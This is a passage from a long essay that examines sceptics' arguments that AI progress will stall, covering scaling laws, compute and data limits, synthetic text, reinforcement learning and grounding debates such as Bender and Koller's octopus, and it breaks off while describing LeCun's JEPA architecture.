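Suppose a training run costs $100 million. By the corrected formula, spending $1 billion instead would cut the reducible error to 66 percent of its original level, $10 billion to 44 percent, and $100 billion to 29 percent. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes a similar claim about ability from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it. If he is right, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, and developers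 will eventually run out of money.

The sceptic can add that the formula predicts only a model's average error over tokens, not its ability to prove theorems or run a company. A model could keep getting slightly better at guessing the next word without ever acquiring the abilities that matter. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* goes further, arguing that intelligence does not lie on a single scale with equal steps, in which case Altman's formula would be meaningless.

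Both points are fair, but the first assumes that developers keep using the same method. A scaling law describes how much a given method improves with more resources, so it cannot predict the gains from better methods. Before Hoffmann and colleagues, the standard advice for using ten times the computing power was to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. They changed this split and trained Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better on a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new split alone was equivalent to having between 1.75 and 4 times the computing power, depending on the size of the budget.

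The formula also has no point at which progress stops, since the loss keeps falling toward E but never reaches it. To argue for a ceiling on ability from this formula, a sceptic has to show that the last small reductions in loss add little ability.

### Loss and ability

Abilities grow somewhat predictably with scale. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law relates the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. This helps developers forecast scores on existing tests, but it is much harder to forecast abilities that no earlier model had.

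*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives unusually direct evidence on this. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models on a body of OpenAI's code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of a chain of thought. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. The loss fell by less than a quarter between GPT-3.5 and that model.

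Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure of capability that companies could use to set limits on development. He expects new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also argues that as the loss nears its unknown floor, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence. This would contradict the sceptics' claim that returns diminish with scale, but it is so far a conjecture.

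In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the fall in loss caused the jump in mathematical performance, because nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period. He also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of measurement. There is therefore good evidence that small reductions in loss have accompanied large gains in ability, but weaker evidence that they caused those gains.

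Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He had led the 2020 work behind the older advice on splitting a budget. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists his figures for four OpenAI models:

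| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Among these models, comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 comes closest to testing pretraining alone, since neither had the training in long reasoning that produced o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a 3 percent lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

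This supports the sceptic's premise that loss and ability differ, but it weakens their conclusion. If ability can improve a lot while loss stays the same, a flattening loss curve does not show that ability is about to flatten.

### The slowdown of 2024

In 2024, sceptics thought they saw scaling reach its limit. In June, Lee (2024) noted in *Anthropic and Google's new mid-sized models are on par with GPT-4o* that leading companies were cutting prices sharply but improving performance only modestly. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Caputo (2025) warned governments in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that their planned AI laws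 relied on a method that "may be hitting a wall".

The figures that OpenAI published two years later largely support these accounts. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The exception was Orion, a large and expensive model that OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Although the loss stayed flat, OpenAI's methods had improved, and the improvements had gone into making models cheaper. Lee reported that GPT-4o cost half as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo, which itself cost a half to a third as much as the original GPT-4. GPT-4o therefore had about the same loss as the original GPT-4 at a quarter to a sixth of the price.

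Developers then raised ability in another way, by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and letting them use more computing power on each answer. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to 25 percent in less than a year. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it had risen from about 10 to 25 percent. These gains had come largely without larger training runs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before.

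Pretraining also began to produce gains again in 2026. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply, starting with GPT-5.3 by Mowshowitz's reading of the graph. OpenAI credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing power. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #162* that Anthropic trained Mythos, a model larger than any of its earlier ones, and believed it was a step change in cyberattack ability.

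Google DeepMind's experience fits both sides of the argument, because scaling still brought improvement but required more spending. In October 2026, the company said that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that one model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. It credited the extra gain to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

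The 2024 reports of a slowdown were right about pretraining at the time. Anyone who inferred that AI as a whole was about to stall overlooked the possibility of a remedy, which developers were already working on.

### Toby Ord on the cost of reasoning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord accepts that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have made AI models more capable, but argues that both become expensive very quickly.

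He starts from charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show accuracy in a mathematics competition rising by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy by only about half as many percentage points as a tenfold increase in the reasoning done at run time. A developer would therefore need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning.

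Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where one generation of GPT models, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took roughly 100 times the computing power. By earlier estimates, the same gain requires about 1,000 times as much reasoning at run time. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as run-time reasoning, so it would have to be scaled up about 1,000,000-fold for the same gain.

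Developers could afford the first millionfold increase in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. Ord estimates that it no more than doubled the total cost of training. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next millionfold increase multiplies the total cost by about 500,000, which nobody can afford. The remaining option is to let models reason for longer. A company pays for training once, but ten times as much reasoning makes every answer cost ten times as much.

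The arithmetic is sound, and anyone who extrapolates the gains of 2025 by assuming that reinforcement learning will keep needing little compute should take it seriously. But the slopes come from one company's early models and one kind of problem. The argument also assumes that the training method stays the same, a weakness of every argument of this type. If researchers find better practice problems, or ways for models to learn more from each attempt, the millionfold figure no longer applies.

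The record since then suggests that methods have improved a great deal. Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model from 2023, though it excludes the experiments that led to the better methods, which also need chips. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic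 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that part.

Customers also seem willing to pay for longer reasoning. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April and November 2026, weekly requests from the company's business users to large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while all their requests grew only 1.4-fold. This shows demand at current prices, but it doesn't show that people would pay for answers that cost a thousand times as much.

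Ord could accept all of this. He doubts that developers can keep improving AI by adding computing power, but if most recent progress has come from better methods, AI could still improve quickly even if he is right.

### Power, chips, time and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the most detailed study of how far computing power can grow, concludes that by 2030 a developer could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, whose training run was larger than GPT-2's by a similar factor.

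Electricity is the tightest of the physical limits. Epoch AI expected that a single site could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A developer could get around local shortages by spreading a training run over several sites, which might together draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations. The range is wide because it depends on how fast utilities can build power plants and transmission lines, and on how much data companies can move between sites.

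The supply of AI chips is also limited, mainly by capacity for advanced packaging (joining the processor to its memory) and memory production. Epoch AI estimated that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. The central estimate of about 100 million would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

Time limits how large a training run can be, and adding chips cannot remove that limit. Training is a series of updates, each of which needs the result of the one before. Every update has to pass data through all the model's layers and back, which takes longer in larger models because they have more layers. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run that could finish in a reasonable time would use between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations, well above the limits set by power and chips. A developer can't get around the time limit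 by training for ten years, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would finish first.

Companies may reach the financial limit before any of these. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital investment in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. At that rate of growth, spending would rise tenfold in about four years. Two tenfold increases would take it to $74 trillion, more than half of what the world now produces in a year. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

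Investors will keep paying only if revenue grows too, and so far it has grown fast. Anthropic's sales reached a rate of $44 billion a year in May 2026, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #167*, and OpenAI had just raised $122 billion from investors. Both sums are very large for young companies, but much less than the industry's planned data centres will cost.

These limits make it very unlikely that computing power can keep growing at its recent pace far into the 2030s. After that, it could grow only as fast as chips become cheaper and the economy expands. This is a strong point for the sceptic, but computing power can still grow a great deal before then. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be at least 2,000 times larger than those behind most of the Claude models of 2026. By the corrected formula, a 10,000-fold increase in computing power cuts the reducible error by about 80 percent, provided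 that developers can find enough text to match. Nobody can say whether AGI is achievable within that range, because no one has worked out what loss it would require.

If returns diminish so that each step in ability needs several times the computing power, a developer that loses a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about American companies that might agree to slow down. It applies equally if money runs short. Spending cuts would slow progress but not undo it, and methods would keep improving, though probably more slowly with fewer chips for experiments.

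### What AI researchers expect

Most researchers in one large survey doubted that scale would be enough. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research with the results of a survey of 475 people. About 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

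The question did not ask when AGI would arrive or whether it is possible, though people often cite this figure as evidence that AGI is far away. A respondent who expected AGI by 2030 through some new idea should have answered "unlikely". The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Someone might have said no if they took the phrase to mean pretraining on ever more text, but yes if it included reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools. Most respondents worked at universities, where few people had seen the newest models before release, although this also meant they had less to gain from optimism.

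Some people in the industry have come close to claiming that scale alone will obviously produce AGI, and the survey is still useful evidence against that claim. It is much weaker evidence about what companies will achieve, since none of them relies on scale alone.

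## Running out of training data

According to the scaling law, a developer who gets more computing power should use it both to build a larger model and to train on more text. Companies can order more chips, but the amount of text people have written is limited. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told Fortune in 2024 that this could slow AI down, because a developer who runs short of data can no longer scale models up efficiently, and scaling has probably been the most important way of improving them.

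### When the text could run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known forecast, compares the stock of public human-written text with the amount of text developers use to train language models.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text on the web from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token corresponds to about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

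Based on experiments with filtered web pages, "Will we run out of data?" assumes that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough for training. It then multiplies that portion by up to five, because a model can usefully read the same text more than once. The result is an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Since this figure already includes ordinary repetition, the fact that models can reread their data does not rebut the forecast that data will run out.

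Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year. The largest published sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, they would match the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens of text in three and a half to four years, while the stock grows by at most 10 percent a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on computing power and gave 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. The date comes sooner if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than the scaling law recommends so that it is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five brings the date forward to 2027, and overtraining by a factor of 100 brings it forward to 2025.

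In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues from the same group had put the median date for using up high-quality text four years earlier, in 2024. They estimated the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can be trained on the same text more than once without much loss raised it by another factor of two to five. The date changed mainly because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text, so any such date is partly a forecast of how training methods will change.

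The first year of the 2026–2032 interval is now almost over. Leading companies keep the sizes of their training sets secret, but indirect evidence suggests that they are not close to using up the stock. LeCun's figure for a typical training set is about 20 trillion tokens, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2024 would have produced sets of roughly 60 to 90 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues' own rule for the amount of text that suits a training run of C operations points the same way:

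D = √(20C/6)

This gives 18 trillion tokens for 10²⁶ operations, which is more compute than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Overtraining would raise the figure, but it would take a great deal of overtraining to reach 300 trillion.

The idea that data had already run out was common in late 2024. That December, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (quoted in Yu and Xiong, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, 2026). He concluded that developers needed a new strategy, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026). But pretraining improved again in 2026, with little growth in the stock of human text since 2024.

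The obvious ways of getting more human text would not help for long. Nature's *The AI revolution is running out of data* (2024) gives Villalobos's estimate that private content, such as messages and closed social media, would delay the bottleneck by a year and a half, even if one company could get all of it without breaking the law. A tenfold increase in the stock of text would delay it by about three years. Ten million people typing all day could add 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Publishers are also closing their sites to AI companies. In the best and most-used web sources, the share of tokens that site owners restrict rose from under 3 percent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 percent in 2024.

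Even so, Villalobos and colleagues do not expect progress to stop. If the text ran out, developers could keep enlarging their models. By the scaling law, this could match the gains from up to 100 times more computing power before levelling off. They also think synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning will probably overcome the shortage. Of the four premises, they provide evidence for a limit but reject the claim that there is no remedy.

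### What repetition buys

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much a model gains from reading the same text repeatedly. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, summarise the result: about four passes are nearly as good as new text, worthwhile gains continue until about 16 passes, and they end at about 40. Muennighoff's team treated repeated text as equivalent to a smaller amount of new text:

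effective tokens = U × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

U is the number of different tokens, *r* is the number of passes, and r₁ determines how quickly repeated passes lose value. If r₁ is 15, for example, four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text by comparing training runs that repeated text with runs on new text. Their main experiment used models of 23 million to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes through the data. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when the training run was short for the model's size, and after about ten when it was long.

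They also found that too much repetition can make a model worse, which the formula above does not allow for. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare, the model ended up with a higher loss than after a single pass over the same text. Larger models were more vulnerable. With a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to four for one of 2 billion. This supports the sceptic, because with a standard training method, a fixed stock of text limits both how large a model is worth building and how long it is worth training.

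Better methods can raise that limit. A large network trained repeatedly on a small text tends to memorise accidental details that don't help with new text, a problem known as overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and strengthened weight decay, a penalty that pulls the network's weights toward zero to discourage memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, larger models kept performing better, up to 140 times the size that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends for that much text.

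Kim and colleagues improved the results further by averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimate that all their changes together would match the standard method's performance with 5.17 times less data. Running many networks at once takes a lot of computation, but they trained a single small network to imitate eight and kept 83 percent of the benefit. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to predict text from inputs with random tokens hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this improved results about as much as having 1.3 times as much data would.

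Developers can also usefully repeat data more times when only part of it is scarce. Sedova and colleagues mixed small amounts of German, mathematics or other specialised text with plentiful general text in over 2,000 training runs. Models could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times, because the general text kept supplying new material. A company short of Swahili or medical text can therefore get more out of it than the four-pass rule suggests.

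Whether such savings are enough depends on how fast demand for text grows. If it grows 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold saving lasts less than two years. But it cannot keep growing that fast if computing power runs into the limits described in the previous section. The largest training run Epoch AI considers feasible for 2030, at 2 × 10²⁹ operations, would need about 820 trillion tokens by the formula above, or 2.7 times the effective stock. About half of Kim and colleagues' saving would cover the gap. However, their estimate assumes unlimited computing power and is based on less than a millionth of the effective stock, so it may not hold for a run of that size.

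### Text written by models

AI models can produce text in almost any quantity. In 2024 OpenAI's models generated about 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year, about as many as the largest training sets contained. This text could ease a shortage of training data only if new models can learn something from it.

In a 2024 paper in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human text, trained a second model on the output of the first, and so on. Within a few generations the models had lost the rarer parts of the original data and were producing nonsense, an effect known as model collapse.

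For example, suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous model. There is a 37 percent chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. If none does, the next model won't learn about it, and neither will any later model in the chain. Common subjects are much less likely to disappear, so the text becomes more and more uniform.

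This kind of collapse depends on replacing the human text with synthetic text at every step. If developers keep the original sentences in the training set, every new model still trains on the ones that mention the disease. Villalobos and colleagues cite four studies, one by Shumailov's own team, as evidence that mixing in human text reduces the damage. Companies have no reason to throw away the human text they hold.

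Collecting *new* human text is harder because AI output is now widespread on the web. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) warns that this output keeps polluting public data. Developers can avoid the problem by using older copies of the web, but those contain nothing about recent events.

Much recent work has models rewrite human documents instead of writing freely. Yu and Xiong's system, for example, turns a sentence about the origin of the Delphi method, a technique for collecting expert opinion, into a question and an answer. The rewritten version contains no new facts, but a network may learn a fact better from several wordings than from one wording repeated. Yu and Xiong trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that the scaling law recommends, plus rewritten versions of it. The rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition, and they found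 no sign of collapse. However, some of the gain may have come from outside the text, because the rewriting system started from a model already trained on a much larger collection.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely removed this advantage in one experiment in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text from before 2023 and had it rewrite the same text. The model's only outside help was a small set of examples showing how to rewrite. They then trained new models of the same size on a mixture of original and rewritten text. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the mixture beat the best result from the original text alone. For the largest size, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 percent to 71 percent as the computing budget grew eightfold.

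Their other experiment tested whether a model can surpass the one that rewrites its data. They extended the scaling law to include the share of rewritten text, fitted it to small models, and used it to plan a training run of 10²² operations with 32 percent rewritten text. The resulting 22-billion-parameter model came within 1.1 percent of the predicted loss. It used about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation and predicted text better on 10 of 16 collections, although the rewriter was slightly better on average. A model therefore isn't necessarily worse than the source of its synthetic data.

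There are also signs that the gains from synthetic text have a ceiling. Roberts and colleagues report that when Qin and colleagues trained models on synthetic mathematics text in 2025, the gains levelled off at about 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of the effective stock of human text. Qin and colleagues (2026) projected that paraphrased text would stop helping models above 7 billion parameters, but results from the 22-billion-parameter model contradict this.

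Even the best rewriting can only help a model learn what the original documents contain. If nobody has written down how a certain alloy behaves at high temperature, paraphrasing existing documents won't add that information.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can supply information that is not in any text. When a model attempts a programming problem, automated tests show which attempts work, even if no person has solved the problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million synthetic examples, without human demonstrations.

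However, a check that returns only pass or fail provides at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens. This is one reason reinforcement learning needs so much computing power.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether language models learn anything new through reinforcement learning. They compared models trained this way with their base models, the same models before that training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts.

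Reinforcement learning can make a model far more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises the chance to 90 percent on 70 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 30. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 63 on average and the base model solves 2. With 256 attempts at each, the trained model solves 70 and the base model solves about 99.

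Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 out of 25, at least one chain of thought was sound. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Training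 on the output of a stronger model did add new patterns of reasoning.

This is good evidence about the models and methods they tested, but it does not show that the limits are permanent. Yue and colleagues think that larger-scale training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. The order of the problems may matter too. If a model solves a hard problem only once in a million attempts, practising on that problem yields almost no rewards. Practice on easier, related problems might raise the chance to one in a hundred, and the hard problem would then become useful practice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) argues that this kind of training can expand a model's reasoning ability.

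The dispute also matters less for agents than for single problems, because errors compound over a long task. If a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right once in 1,000 attempts, it would complete the task about once in 10³⁰ attempts, assuming nothing checks the individual steps. If training raises the success rate to one half per step, the model completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. Measured by pass@k, the model may have learned nothing new at any step, but it can now complete a task that the base model would never have completed in practice.

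The most striking recent evidence is that AI models have solved open problems in mathematics. Their training text cannot have contained proofs that nobody had found, so these models can go beyond what people have written. But reinforcement learning may not be the cause, since pretraining improved too. To find out, researchers would have to give the base models many attempts at the same problems.

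### Fields without cheap checks

Answers in mathematics, programming and much of cybersecurity can be checked quickly and easily, so a shortage of human text is a weak reason to expect AI to stall there. The scarcity argument is much stronger in medicine, law, business strategy and the social sciences. A doctor may not learn for years whether a treatment was the right choice, and good lawyers can disagree about which of two arguments is better. Another model can grade the answers, but training then rewards any answer that model grades highly, even when the grade is wrong. Skills learned in mathematics may carry over to these fields, though Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether the success of synthetic data would extend to them.

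Companies are trying to make up for the shortage of training data by paying for expert judgement. 姚 reports that the data supplier Snorkel AI increased its revenue 18-fold in a year and is now worth more than $3.5 billion. In one project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model identified patients' HER-2 status, which affects the choice of cancer treatment, with 93 percent accuracy.

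That approach works when experts already know the right answer and the task is narrow enough for a few thousand examples to cover it. A whole profession would take far more expert time, and no expert can label the outcome of a new drug or a five-year business plan in advance.

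## Grounding, bodies and world models

Some sceptics think no amount of text could teach a machine about the world. People connect words to things by seeing, handling and using those things. Philosophers and linguists call this connection grounding, and these sceptics argue that a system trained only on text never acquires it.

### Dreyfus and Searle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence depends on having a body. AI researchers at the time mostly built programs from explicit facts and rules, but Dreyfus objected that people rarely rely on these. Someone who enters a room sees a chair as a place to sit because they have a body that bends at the knees and gets tired. A program would need a list of facts about chairs, a rule for which facts matter when, another rule for applying that rule, and so on without end.

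Dreyfus's argument was a good diagnosis of rule-based programs. But an LLM learns from examples which parts of a text help predict the next word. Nobody gives it a rule for what is relevant, so the endless chain of rules never starts. Dreyfus may still be right that some skills require a body, but this argument does not establish which ones.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. The book lists which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the characters that come in. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

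In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller point out that Searle starts from the premise that manipulating symbols can produce perfect replies. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a machine that can do everything in writing that a person can. He also did not think a body would help. When critics suggested putting the program in a robot, he answered that its cameras would only supply more symbols.

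### The octopus test

Bender and Koller make a bolder claim, that a system trained only on the form of language will eventually give itself away. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. Their thought experiment runs as follows:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns.
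2. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation.
3. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning.
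4. A bear attacks A, who has nothing but some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it cannot connect the words to real objects.

When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They argued that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

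The bear is a poor test, however, because text contains plenty about sharpening sticks and frightening off bears, and a current chatbot can combine that information into usable advice. The octopus could not pick out a stick from a pile of objects, but it doesn't need to, because A can see the sticks.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others. If meaning is defined as a relation between language and something outside it, it follows almost directly that a system that only ever deals with language has no access to meaning. The definition does not imply that such a system must perform badly, so that prediction needs its own evidence.

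Guerzhoy disputes that prediction in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024). He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could not touch the planets and at first had no idea why they moved, but developed theories by seeking the simplest explanation of what they saw. The octopus could do the same with the messages. It might notice that some words appear when the tide turns, and work from conversations about tides toward conversations about physics. Guerzhoy also points out that Bender and Koller expected that a pure language model could not learn arithmetic, and that even small transformers have since learned addition.

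His reply has a limit, because some competing theories fit the messages equally well. The octopus could learn from the text how things are related without learning which things they are. For example, if it swapped the meanings of "left" and "right" throughout, the text might not reveal the mistake.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn this kind of ambiguity into a theorem. For any system that sees only an utterance U, the probability of recovering the intended meaning M is at most

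P(correct) ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − h) / log₂(m − 1)

where *m* is the number of possible meanings, H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, that remains once the utterance is known, and *h* is a correction of at most one bit. They tested the bound on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, as in "Have chewing gum?", and the task was to recover the pronoun. The theorem puts the ceiling at about 93 percent. A simple method that copied the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessed "I", got 85 percent. None of the six models tested did much better.

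The bound is valid, but it applies equally to a person who reads the same single line. An LLM normally sees the conversation so far, which Cheng and Cotterell count as context but did not provide. They show that one sentence may contain little information, but this does not establish what a system can learn from trillions of sentences.

Bender and Koller also say their argument does not cover systems that learn from more than form. They give the example of a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, but has never seen what a program does when it runs. They say it could not execute a program correctly. Reinforcement learning on code that has to pass tests now supplies the missing connection between code and what it does.

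### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun's argument is about physics more than meaning. According to The Decoder, he accepts that predicting tokens works for language, because a dictionary is finite, but says it fails for video, where the list of possible futures is endless. An LLM can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, but a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A network trained to predict a single picture with low average error tends to produce a blur. If a ball may bounce left or right, the guess with the lowest average error shows a faint ball on each side.

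A large number of possible outcomes does not by itself make prediction impossible. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, yet an LLM can write one by generating a token at a time. Modern video generators can likewise produce one sharp future without listing the others. LeCun has a stronger argument that predicting every detail is wasteful, since a robot crossing a garden does not need the position of each leaf.

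His alternative, proposed in 2022, is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). In a version built for planning, it works like this:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, *z*.
2. A predictor takes *z* and a possible action, and predicts the *z* of the next image.
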